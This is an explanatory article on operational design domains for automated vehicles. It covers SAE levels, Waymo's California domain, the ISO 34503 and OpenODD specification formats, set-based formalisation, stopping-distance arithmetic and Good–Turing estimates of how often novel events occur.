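# Operational design domains: limiting in advance what an automated vehicle or robot can meet

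## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The term comes from automated driving, where builders use an ODD to keep a vehicle away from situations they did not prepare it for, so that they don't have to prepare it for everything.

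Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has declared such a domain for California. According to its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), the domain covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at any speed limit and any time of day. It includes all rain and fog, and the only weather it excludes for driverless operation is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. The domain is also limited to a mapped area, in which Electrek (2026) counts 12 counties in the north of the state and six in the south, including San Francisco, Sacramento, Los Angeles and San Diego. Fresno is outside that area, so even a dry street there at noon is outside the domain.

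Waymo can also tighten these limits from day to day for some or all of its cars, at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather. The declared domain is therefore the widest range of places and conditions in which the cars may drive.

### The SAE definition and the levels of automation

The standard definition comes from SAE International, an engineering association. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines an operational design domain as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. They can also require the road to have certain features, such as clear lane markings, or to lack others. The International Organization for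 Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text.

Each feature has only one domain, however many conditions define it, and the feature works as designed only while all of them are met. For example, if a system is designed for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, the car leaves its domain when a storm begins, even if it is still in slow traffic on a freeway.

The term "operational design domain" is about ten years old. The first edition of J3016, in 2014, used "driving mode", meaning a type of vehicle operation such as merging onto an expressway or driving slowly in a traffic jam. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the September 2016 revision, defined "operational design domain" and preferred it for many of the uses "driving mode" had served. One of its examples was a system that works only on a military base,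 only below 25 miles per hour and only in daylight. "Driving mode" doesn't obviously cover limits on location or time of day, and by 2021 SAE International advised against the older term as imprecise and too narrow.

Three more terms from J3016 come up constantly:

- The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, signalling. Choosing the destination is not part of it.
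- The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or the vehicle leaves its domain. Either a human takes over the driving, or the human or the system brings the vehicle to a safe stop.
- The *minimal risk condition* is that stop: a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. Depending on the circumstances it may mean halting in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder or something more elaborate.

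With these terms SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, according to who does what.

| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who performs the fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Human, while the system either steers or controls speed | Human | Limited |
| 2 | System steers and controls speed; human watches the road and supervises | Human | Limited |
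| 3 | System | Human, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | Unlimited |

"Driver assistance" usually means Level 2. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. At Level 3 a human must stay ready to take over, whereas the occupants of a Level 4 car are passengers and could be asleep. Waymo's driverless cars are Level 4.

Level 4 and Level 5 differ only in the domain, which is limited at Level 4 and unlimited at Level 5. To count as unlimited, a Level 5 system would have to drive anywhere in its region of the world, and in all road conditions, where a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. A white-out snowstorm, a flooded road or glare ice could still stop it, and it would then pull over and wait. Waymo's California domain comes a good part of the way towards Level 5, since it includes rain, fog, rural roads and night driving, but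 it remains Level 4 because it is limited to a mapped area and excludes snow.

A higher-level system can be easier to engineer than a lower-level one. Driverless airport shuttles have worked at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind barriers. A Level 3 system on open roads must handle much more, including mixed traffic and bad weather. The level alone leaves out most of what a buyer or regulator would want to know, which is why SAE International wants a description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 to give both the level and the domain.

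### A design choice

The maker sets a vehicle's domain, and its limits don't only reflect which roads are easy enough. Some limits come from what the sensors and software can do and some from the vehicle itself. SAE International notes in a footnote that others may come from business considerations, such as revenue potential and risk management. The map alone does not show which kind of reason lies behind a given boundary.

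Sacramento's streets, for example, were outside the domain that California had approved for Waymo's driverless service until 20 November 2025 and inside it from 21 November, although the streets themselves had not changed. Waymo's new declaration changed only the geography and the vehicle models covered. It kept the wording on road types, speeds, weather and hours from the version that the state had approved in March. Waymo describes its technology as highly transferable to new environments, but it also puts each new area through a validation process before it runs cars there without a driver. If the company is right about the transfer, the boundary of its approved area depends at least as much on where it has collected evidence as on where the cars could drive.

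A feature's level of automation also depends on what its maker designed it to do. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, and that a Level 5 feature would not drop to Level 4 merely because it met a road it could not handle. A declared domain is likewise a claim by the maker and needs separate evidence to support it.

### What the maker declares, what occurs and what the law permits

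The design domain, the operational domain and the area where a vehicle may legally operate can differ, though people often treat them as the same.

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), a draft of the standard for describing domains, defines the *operational domain* as the real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience. The *target operational domain* covers only the conditions that the system may experience during its deployment. Some of those may lie outside the design domain, according to the glossary of the British standards body BSI (2023). The *current operational domain* covers only the conditions that the system is experiencing now.

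Suppose a company runs robotaxis all year in a city that gets snow on four days each winter, but its design domain excludes snow. Snow is then in the target operational domain but not in the design domain. On most days the current operational domain fits inside the design domain, but on the four snowy days it does not, and the cars must stay in the depot or detect the snow and stop. According to the ISO draft, this kind of mismatch is normal, because no practical definition of a domain will cover every attribute or occurrence of the place where the system works. Under the draft, makers should therefore define the boundary objectively and build in a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

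The *legally permitted area* depends on a government's decision. It is especially easy to confuse with the design domain in California, where the permit is based on the manufacturer's own declaration. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the manufacturer identifies its domain in an application to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether the cars may use public roads. The Commission decides separately whether the company may collect fares. The Department approved Waymo's present map on 21 November 2025, and the Commission approved paid driverless service across it on 14 August 2026. For almost nine months, Sacramento was in Waymo's approved design domain, but Waymo could not charge for driverless rides there.

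A company can have permission to operate in an area before it is ready to offer service there. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*, reported that Waymo still had to set up depots, charging and other local infrastructure in the new territory. A map of where people can hail a car is therefore a poor guide to what the system can do.

### Three responses to novelty

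A novel situation is one unlike those the system's makers designed, trained and tested it for. There are broadly three ways to deal with such a situation: exclude it in advance, recognise it and stop, or handle it.

The airport shuttle is one of the purest cases of exclusion. It runs on a fixed course that is sheltered from weather, and physical barriers keep out other traffic and pedestrians. The shuttle doesn't need to be able to respond to cyclists, because they cannot get onto the course. Exclusion requires someone to foresee a danger and have a means of keeping it out, but the vehicle doesn't have to understand that danger while it is running.

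An automated vehicle can stop when it meets something it can't handle despite the limits on its domain. In an example from SAE International, a Level 4 vehicle stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A distant human looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the human advises and the vehicle does the driving. In a companion example, the vehicle comes upon unannounced roadworks and the human supplies a path around them. The roadworks are expressly inside the vehicle's domain, but they are still novel, because a situation can be unfamiliar even when every declared condition holds.

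To stop safely, a system must detect that it has met conditions it cannot handle, which is hard, and it must find a place to stop where it will do no harm, which can also be hard. When Waymo sought approval for its wider area, San Diego's transit agency protested to the California Public Utilities Commission that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Commission staff ruled that the protest fell outside the grounds they could consider, so they did not decide whether the concern was justified.

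A system handles a problem when it copes unaided. SAE International describes a Level 3 highway system whose domain requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system carries on by using its digital map, its other sensors or the vehicle ahead. When they later fade again and stay faded, it prompts the human to take over. A brief lapse like the first need not count as leaving the domain, since the system determines when a change in conditions calls for the fallback.

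Real vehicles combine all three, in very different proportions. The shuttle depends almost entirely on exclusion. Waymo's declaration excludes snowy roads and everywhere outside a mapped area, but it admits nearly everything else that can happen on a city street. Most of the strange events that a San Francisco robotaxi meets will therefore fall inside its domain, and the car has to recognise or handle them.

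### Why engineers like to exclude

Excluding some conditions makes demonstrating a vehicle's safety a finite task. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, starts from the problem that a road vehicle must be safe under all conditions, but its makers can often demonstrate safe automated driving only under some. For example, a camera may work badly when bright sun strikes it at an angle, and water or ice may lengthen the stopping distance. Once the makers have written down such limits, they must show that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when conditions fall outside them, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human or by achieving a minimal risk condition.

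This is much less than showing that the vehicle can drive safely everywhere. For example, if a team distinguishes ten types of road, four levels of light and six kinds of weather, it has 240 combinations to deal with, even before considering other road users. Excluding snow removes 40 of them. The team must still make the vehicle detect snow and stop for it, but that is usually less work than making it drive in snow.

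The domain also guides testing. Under the ISO draft, one of the first steps in checking a system is to analyse its domain and derive test scenarios from it. Engineers can then sort each scenario as inside the domain, outside it or on the boundary, and compare the set with the definition to find gaps. They also test outside the domain, for instance to confirm that the system refuses to engage there. The results go into a safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A defined list of roads and weather conditions gives the safety case a stated scope, which a case for "driving" in general would lack. When the evidence for part of that scope is insufficient, Hawkins recommends restricting the domain further.

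If the makers leave an important condition out of the definition, Hawkins warns, they may never consider it in the safety work, and it can become a hazard that nobody anticipated. A maker who explicitly excludes snow knows that the vehicle must be able to detect it, but one who overlooks snow has no reason to build a detector. Published lists of conditions help to catch such gaps. According to Hawkins, none of them guarantees completeness, so engineers have to judge each definition case by case and keep revising it for as long as the system is in use.

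## How a domain is specified

A maker specifies a domain by working through a list of attributes, such as the type of road and the amount of rain, and stating which values of each its system can handle. Much of the difficulty is in making the list complete, because a maker can easily leave out a condition that matters.

### The ISO 34503 taxonomy

The international standard for such lists is ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually called ISO 34503. ISO published it that August, a year after the draft, mainly for systems at Levels 3 and 4. It arranges the attributes in a taxonomy with three top-level branches.

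| Branch | Contents | Sample attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed position | Zones, road types, lanes, slopes, signs, road surface, junctions |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, atmosphere and data connections | Temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates, illumination, connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Other road users, the automated vehicle itself |

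A traffic light changes colour and a drawbridge opens and closes, but both stay in the same place, so both count as scenery.

The lower levels of the hierarchy are specific. Lane markings, for example, can be clear, blurred, temporary or absent, and makers should measure curves by their radius. Zones include school zones, ports, mobile roadworks and "interference zones", such as streets between tall buildings, where a vehicle can lose its positioning signal.

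Organizations other than manufacturers can also write a definition. For example, a city council that wants to buy a driverless shuttle service can use the same taxonomy to set out the conditions in which the shuttles must work.

### Rules for including and excluding values

ISO lets the writer choose how detailed to make the definition, but a definition that includes an attribute also includes all its predefined sub-attributes, even those it doesn't mention. "Rainfall" with no qualification therefore covers a downpour. If the system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, the maker should put that figure in the definition.

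Similarly, everything inside a declared zone belongs to the domain unless the maker explicitly excludes it. A maker that outlines a district on a map is therefore claiming that its system can handle every awkward junction and school gate there that it hasn't excluded.

Attributes can depend on one another. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 kilometres per hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain, so that a short cloudburst does not take the vehicle out of its domain. The maker has to give an objective measure for every attribute. "Busy traffic" is not specific enough on its own, because two people could disagree about whether a road was busy.

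Makers may leave out attributes that are irrelevant to their system and add new ones if the taxonomy does not adequately describe the system's surroundings. Each new attribute must go in the right branch, come with a justification and an objective measure, and not conflict with existing attributes.

Like the 2022 draft, ISO's published standard leaves requirements for monitoring these attributes outside its scope. It does describe the purpose of monitoring, which is to compare present conditions with the definition and anticipate a boundary early enough for the vehicle to respond. The draft stated that the system "shall" perceive its operating conditions, but the final text changes "shall" to "will", which turns a requirement into a description. ISO still requires makers to define attributes in a way that lets the system determine whether it remains within them. But if a maker declares a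 limit on smoke, for example, the standard doesn't specify how accurately the vehicle must measure smoke.

### PAS 1883 and OpenODD

Much of ISO 34503 comes from PAS 1883, a British document that BSI published in 2020 as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. PAS 1883 already had the same three branches and many of the same attributes. It also excludes monitoring requirements from its scope, although one clause requires the system to monitor itself and its domain attributes.

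PAS 1883 used to be a rival taxonomy to ISO 34503, but the current edition, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is a free guide to applying that standard. BSI removed the material that ISO 34503 had superseded. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* set out a scope for consultation that includes worked descriptions of how wind and rain vary over space and time, and extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users such as cyclists.

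OpenODD is designed for computers by ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers, toolmakers and research institutes. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 as a data model with formats for exchanging domain definitions, including spreadsheets and YAML, a common text format for structured data. A program can translate a definition from one format to another. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports that a Volkswagen engineer at ASAM's 2026 seminar described the use of OpenODD at MOIA America, the group's autonomous-mobility affiliate.

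With a machine-readable definition, a program can compare the conditions expected in a place with those a vehicle can handle. ASAM's earlier concept paper for OpenODD gives the example of a city with traffic of any density moving at up to 60 kilometres per hour, with cyclists but no lorries, in sun, rain, fog or snow. The vehicle can handle light or medium traffic, without cyclists, in sun or rain, and has a top speed of 50. It is not allowed to drive itself in that city because it cannot handle dense traffic, cyclists, fog or snow. Its top speed does not rule it out, because it has to cope with other traffic moving at 60 but does not have to drive that fast itself.

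### The domain as a set

The comparison works because a domain is, mathematically, a set of combinations of values. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, sets this out formally. Take a list of *n* attributes and let *D*₁, *D*₂, …, *D*ₙ be the sets of values that each can have. The operational domain is then every possible combination:

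OD = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₙ

This includes combinations that never occur, such as heavy snow at 35 °C, so it is larger than the set of conditions a vehicle could meet.

A specification is a finite collection of statements about the attributes. Shakeri's example has three: the road is a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 kilometres per hour. Each statement is true or false at a given time and place, and the specification is true when all three are. In slightly simplified notation, the design domain is the part of the operational domain where the specification holds:

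ODD = { *x* in OD : Spec(*x*) is true }

To check whether a vehicle is in its domain, one evaluates the specification using the current value of every attribute. The result is always yes or no.

Shakeri uses the formalism to argue that ISO's list is a taxonomy of the operational domain, not of the design domain as ISO describes it, because its attributes describe the surroundings of vehicles in general. A design domain belongs to one particular system and changes when the makers change the sensors.

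Restrictions on several attributes quickly shrink the set of allowed conditions. If a team uses five attributes with four values each and allows two values of each, 32 of the 1,024 possible combinations remain.

| Attribute | Possible values | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Motorway, primary road, local road, car park | Motorway, primary road |
| Rain | None, light, moderate, heavy | None, light |
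| Light | Day, dusk, lit night, unlit night | Day, dusk |
| Wind | Calm, moderate, strong, storm | Calm, moderate |
| Traffic | Empty, light, medium, dense | Light, medium |

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations, of which 2⁵ = 32 are in the domain. Each restriction removes only half the values of one attribute, but together they remove about 97 per cent of the combinations. They could exclude a much smaller share of driving, because the 32 remaining combinations might include most trips on an ordinary weekday.

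The team can also exclude a combination without excluding either of its parts. If the vehicle can use motorways and can drive in light rain, but not both at once, the team adds the statement "not (motorway and light rain)". This removes another eight combinations and leaves 24.

### An attribute nobody listed

Suppose heavy rain overnight has left half a metre of water in a dip on a primary road. By morning the rain has stopped, the wind is calm and traffic is light. All five attributes have allowed values, so the specification is true and the road is inside the domain.

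The specification does not mention water, so it neither admits nor excludes deep water. The flooded road and a dry road in the same weather have the same five values, so an engineer who checks all 32 combinations will not find the flood.

The ISO taxonomy would help this team somewhat, because it has a heading for the road surface, where standing water is an obvious thing to consider. Even so, robotaxis have had trouble with flooded roads in service, and a team that remembers floods can forget something else.

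Koopman and Fratrik argued in 2019 that the list of relevant conditions, objects and events is long and hard to complete. Shakeri mentions terrain and weather among the factors they listed, but a maker also has to consider what a vehicle might meet and what those things might do. A list that covers every road and weather condition could still omit horses, or the possibility that a horse bolts. The list also goes out of date. Shared electric scooters were almost unknown on city streets before 2017, so even a careful list from 2015 could easily have omitted them.

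Standards bodies largely accept this. ISO relies on the fallback to cover what a definition misses, and it lets makers extend the taxonomy. ASAM says in its concept paper that the taxonomy can never be exhaustive, because nobody can specify every aspect of an open world beforehand. It says the definition, however, can and must be complete relative to the taxonomy, with every listed attribute clearly inside or outside the domain.

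Relative completeness is useful because a program can check it and catch omissions, such as a maker forgetting to fill in the line for fog. But it doesn't protect against a condition that is missing from the taxonomy, which was the harder part of the problem Koopman and Fratrik raised. The fallback doesn't fully solve this either, since the vehicle must first detect that something is wrong.

### Permissive and restrictive definitions

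A definition also needs a default for the attributes it does not mention. A *permissive* definition allows everything the maker has not excluded, while a *restrictive* one allows only what the maker has included. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), OpenODD lets makers choose the default for the whole definition or for individual attributes.

The choice makes a large difference to the flooded road. Suppose somebody adds water depth to the taxonomy as a sixth attribute, with the values none, shallow, knee-deep and deeper. The taxonomy now has 4,096 combinations, and each of the original 32 has split into four, but the old specification still has no statement about water.

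- Under a permissive default, all 128 of the resulting combinations are in the domain, including 32 with the deepest water. This is the basic assumption that Shakeri makes: if a specification does not mention road types, for example, the system can operate on all of them.
- Under a restrictive default, as in one syntax that ASAM proposed, an attribute without a statement stays at its default value. If that value is "none", the 32 combinations with a dry road remain in the domain and the other 96 are out.

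ASAM recommends considering the restrictive default for the definition as a whole. It quotes a 2020 design document from MUSICC, a project on test scenarios for automated vehicles. According to that document, an unforeseen feature must be outside the domain because the system is unlikely to have been "specifically designed to function" with it. A permissive definition would leave the status of such a feature unclear. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), which develops another machine-readable format, also leaves permissive definitions aside for now.

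The restrictive default is safer, but one of its two weaknesses is that it applies only to attributes already in the taxonomy. Before anyone added water depth, the vehicle's check of the five original values would have classified the flooded road as inside the domain under either default. MUSICC's reading could help an investigator show afterwards that the vehicle was somewhere it was not designed to be, but it would not have stopped the vehicle from driving into the water.

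The other weakness is that hardly any real street would qualify if makers took the principle literally. Every street has some feature that nobody listed, such as the colour of its front doors, and most of these features are harmless. Somebody still has to decide which ones matter, although the default was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

### The domain and the training data

Automated vehicles rely heavily on models that learn from recorded examples, for instance to recognise pedestrians. The training data may omit some situations in the vehicle's domain and include others outside it. For example, a hypothetical taxi may drive only in the eastern half of a city, and never in snow. Its training data could still include recordings made in snow, and could lack a type of junction found in the eastern half.

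| | Similar to the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the domain** | Light traffic on a familiar street | A parade float on the same street |
| **Outside the domain** | An ordinary street just west of the boundary | A street under deep snow |

The street to the west is outside the domain, although the model would probably handle it well. The company loses some business through this kind of restriction, but the taxi is no less safe.

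The parade float is the dangerous case because, like unannounced roadworks, it can appear when every declared condition holds. Narrowing the domain makes some such surprises rarer but cannot remove them all, because a domain describes conditions and only broadly what happens in them. In ISO's terms, the domain sets out the operating conditions, while the behaviour of other road users belongs to a *scenario*, a particular course of events. A definition that allows pedestrians therefore allows both a pedestrian crossing at the lights and one running across four lanes of traffic.

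A domain can contain infinitely many situations, because quantities such as speed and temperature vary continuously, but a company can record only a finite number of them. A domain's definition also specifies which conditions are allowed without giving their frequency. Fog at dusk on a steep road may be as much a part of the domain as sunshine on a level one, yet rarely appear in the data.

Engineers can look for some of these gaps. ASAM intended OpenODD partly for people who label recordings and need to estimate how completely their data cover a domain. In the example with 32 combinations, they could count the recordings for each one and send cars out to collect more where there were few. But even if the company had recordings from all 32, the parade float might be in none of them, because each combination includes everything that can happen on that kind of road in that weather.

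A domain's definition also has to place each situation either inside or outside the domain, whereas similarity to the training data is a matter of degree. A cyclist with a large box on the back is a little unusual, and a cyclist towing a piano is much more so. A domain monitor, the part of the system that checks whether the declared conditions still hold, would give the same result for both. To recognize that the piano is more unusual, the vehicle needs some other way to judge how unfamiliar a situation is.

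## What restrictions on place, road, speed and weather remove

Limits on place, road type, weather and time of day work mainly by keeping certain things away from a vehicle. A speed limit keeps little away, but it gives the vehicle more time to respond and makes its mistakes less harmful. Whichever limits a maker chooses, some unfamiliar events remain inside the domain. Statisticians have a way to estimate how often these events will occur. Engineers disagree about whether there are too many kinds to deal with one at a time.

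### Place

A geofence is a boundary on a map that confines the vehicle to an area or keeps it out of one. It lets the company know in advance which streets the vehicle will use. The company can map every lane, kerb and traffic light on those streets and drive them many times with a human at the wheel. When the vehicle comes to a junction, its software already has the layout, but it still has to check that the layout is up to date and deal with whatever is moving.

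A geofence also excludes anything found only outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign, which lies outside the domain of a vehicle built for Europe. Other regional differences include blue stop signs, horizontal traffic lights and the side of the road people drive on. A company that stays in one region can leave the foreign versions out of its training and testing.

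If the operating area is small enough, the streets can be modified too. In Mobility Engineering's *Building Geofences to Speed AV Adoption*, Steffen Hartmann of the car-parts supplier Continental describes mounting sensors on city infrastructure, where they have a better view of pedestrians stepping out from between parked cars and can send vehicles a warning. Installing them on every road in a country would be very expensive.

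A map shows the streets as they were when last surveyed. Koopman and Fratrik (2019) argue in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* that validating a self-driving car takes far more than geofencing. Their list of temporary obstacles includes spills, floods, landslides and downed power lines. Even if every vehicle in a fleet reports obstacles to a shared map, one vehicle has to find each obstacle first.

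Maps also leave out most local customs. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, mentions some from around Pittsburgh, such as residents putting out chairs to reserve parking spaces and students who are late for class running from the bus across a busy road. A geofence makes it feasible for a company to test in one city long enough to learn its customs, but the company will have to learn others in the next city.

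### Road type

Restricting a vehicle to certain types of road excludes some kinds of road user and manoeuvre. On a typical motorway, the law bans pedestrians and cyclists, a central barrier separates the two directions of traffic, and vehicles join and leave by slip roads. So the vehicle never has to turn across oncoming traffic or stop at a pedestrian crossing.

A domain that excludes one kind of road user also excludes everything that road user might do. Koopman and Fratrik point out that an event may not apply to a vehicle if the domain includes none of the objects involved in it. In a domain without pedestrians, the vehicle will not meet someone crossing in the middle of the block, a child running after a ball or a passer-by directing traffic.

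Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, had an unusually narrow domain. *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) lists its limits as of April that year. Drive Pilot worked only on the Autobahn, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The road needed at least two lanes and visible markings, and could not include a tunnel. In heavy rain the system asked the driver to take over.

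These limits make more sense together than separately. Motorways are simple, but traffic on them is fast. City streets are slower but more crowded and complicated. A system that works only in motorway traffic jams has both a simple road and a low speed, but it can do very little of the driving.

Rules and barriers make pedestrians rare on a motorway but don't exclude them. Someone whose car has broken down may walk along the hard shoulder. A deer may also jump the fence, or a mattress may fall off a lorry. Outside traffic jams, the vehicle meets these hazards at high speed. It may also handle them badly, because its training data probably include few people on foot beside a motorway.

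### Weather and time of day

Limits on weather and time of day reduce the vehicle's exposure to conditions that impair its sensors or its grip on the road. Cameras need a minimum amount of light, and rain and fog hide or blur what is in front of them. Mud, salt spray and squashed insects can also cover a sensor. Grip determines how hard the vehicle can brake, and it can change sharply over a short distance.

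The software may perform poorly even when the sensors work properly. If engineers train a vision model on daytime images and use it at night, the brightness and contrast of its input change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. Hodge and colleagues call this a *covariate shift*, meaning that the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes while the relation between inputs and correct labels, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Restricting the vehicle to daylight avoids this shift.

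Weather also changes what people wear and do. Koopman recalls that an early perception system his team tested had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A ban on driving in rain would have kept most yellow raincoats away from that system, but not road workers, who wear yellow in dry weather too.

A model trained on dry and wet roads may have no data on damp ones, and Koopman warns that it might treat a damp road as entirely dry or entirely wet. As with the flooded road, a limit on rainfall does not cover water that remains after the rain, so the maker also needs a limit on road surface conditions. Neither limit helps much with spilled oil or sand on a dry day unless the vehicle can detect the loss of grip.

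In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) measured how conditions affect the software that finds objects in an automated vehicle's camera images. They ran a publicly available detector on street images from BDD100K, a collection labelled by weather, type of scene and time of day. They recorded where the detector missed objects and measured each image's brightness, contrast and clarity. A learning algorithm then sorted the images into ten groups, so that the images in each group had similar conditions.

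The detector was unreliable in two of the ten groups of images. One contained dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights, and the other, images of city streets on overcast days with particular values of brightness, contrast and clearness. A group of daylight images of snowy city streets counted as reliable. Salvi and colleagues used these results to define a domain in ISO's format. The definition allowed snow, night driving and highways but excluded the conditions of the two unreliable groups. The domain covered 87 per cent of the images they had set aside for checking.

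A maker who used common sense to ban snow and allow clear and overcast weather would have excluded some images the detector handled well and kept some it handled badly. Labels such as "overcast" only roughly describe the conditions that affect a camera. But the result does not justify letting a car drive in snow, because snow also affects grip, which a study of images cannot measure.

A detector can still make many errors after a maker has excluded the worst conditions. Salvi and colleagues estimated, with an allowance for sampling error, that even inside the domain the detector would miss an object in about 23 per cent of images. A single miss need not cause a crash. In their example of a stopped car ahead, the camera takes ten images a second. Once the car has been detected, the tracking software loses it only after nine misses in a row, and another five would then lead to a crash. The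 estimate is for one detector working from still images, and a real vehicle would normally have other sensors.

### Speed

To see what a speed limit does, consider how far a vehicle travels before it stops. During its reaction time *t*, it continues at its original speed *v* and covers a distance of *vt*. It then brakes with a constant deceleration *a*. Its speed takes a time of *v*/*a* to fall to zero, and its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/(2*a*). The total stopping distance is:

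*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Suppose the reaction time is 0.5 seconds. The vehicle might brake at 6 metres per second squared on a dry road and at half that rate on a slippery one.

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry road | Stopping distance, slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 16 m | 26 m |
| 60 km/h | 31 m | 55 m |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | 93 m |
| 105 km/h | 85 m | 156 m |

A car at 105 kilometres per hour is going about 2.6 times as fast as one at 40, but it needs more than five times the distance to stop on a dry road, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

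The vehicle has to recognise an obstacle from at least this far away. If it can recognise a stopped car in fog only within 50 metres, the same formula gives a maximum safe speed of about 78 kilometres per hour on a dry road and 57 on a slippery one. A sensor's advertised range is not enough for this comparison, because the sensor may pick up a faint signal from an object long before the software can tell what the object is.

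Bad weather can shorten the distance the vehicle can see and lengthen the distance it needs to stop. A maker may therefore want to lower the speed limit in rain instead of excluding rain, as in the ISO example where the limit drops from 70 to 40.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model for keeping safe distances between vehicles. They found that the state of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the surroundings all complicate the physics. On a downhill slope of 10 per cent, for example, gravity reduces braking by about 1 metre per second squared, which lengthens the stopping distance of a car travelling at 105 kilometres per hour on a dry road to nearly 100 metres. Koopman and colleagues warn that a car that allows for the worst case in every such factor may have to drive much more cautiously,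 and that in some situations it still cannot guarantee safety.

A lower speed gives an automated car more time to deal with an object it can't identify. Suppose a wardrobe has fallen onto a dry road, and the car detects something there from 50 metres away. At 40 kilometres per hour, the software can spend another three seconds trying to identify it, and the car can still stop in time. At 105 kilometres per hour, the car would hit the wardrobe at about 74 kilometres per hour even if it reacted within the usual half a second. The slower car is no better at recognising wardrobes, but it doesn't need to be, because it can stop and ask a remote human for help.

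The slower car also does less damage if it fails to stop, since a car at 105 kilometres per hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 40. But some mistakes are serious at any speed. A car that pulls away while somebody is lying under it can kill them at walking pace. Limiting the car's speed also doesn't slow other vehicles, such as a lorry about to run a red light.

### Estimating how often something new will happen

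A maker who has chosen a domain will want to know how often its vehicles will meet types of event they have never met before. It can estimate the total probability of these new types from the events its vehicles have already met. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this estimation problem to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

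Their method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If a company has recorded *n* events, and *N*₁ types appear only once among them, then:

chance that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ *N*₁/*n*

We can see why this works by treating each event in the record as if it had happened last. It would have been new only if no other event in the record had the same type. This is true of exactly *N*₁ of the *n* events, so the proportion that would have been new is *N*₁/*n*.

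The estimate is slightly too high on average. If type *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the estimate averages the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types, while the true chance averages the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The difference is at most 1/*n*, or 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 events.

Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 events, such as encounters with other road users and obstacles, and 120 types of event appear just once. The chance that the next event is of a new type is then about 1.2 per cent. If it records 8,000 events in a narrower domain and 30 types appear just once, the chance there is about 0.4 per cent. If its fleet has 1,000 events a day, the company should initially expect about twelve events of new types each day in the wider domain and about four in the narrower one.

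Most new types of event may be harmless, such as a pedestrian in an unusual hat. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) therefore count an event as new only if the system fails in a way it has not failed before. A maker could apply the same rule to driving errors, but it would then miss strange events that the vehicle survived by luck.

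The estimate rests on two main assumptions, and both can fail on the road.

- *The events are independent draws from conditions that stay the same.* Data from the summer may say little about winter, and a city can acquire a new kind of vehicle, as many did with electric scooters. Events also come in clusters. If one parade supplies forty recordings of floats, floats do not count as a type seen once, even though the fleet has come across them on only one occasion. The estimate is then too low.
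- *Everyone agrees what counts as a type.* If "cyclist" is a single type, a cyclist towing a piano is not new. If the engineers distinguish cyclists by what they are carrying, it is. The same recordings can therefore give very different estimates.

Li and colleagues show how much predicting failures from test results depends on conditions staying the same. If the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one test to the next, a tester could learn nothing about the next test from past results. Testers can correct for a difference between the test conditions and the conditions of use, such as too many test miles driven at night, but only if they know how the two differ.

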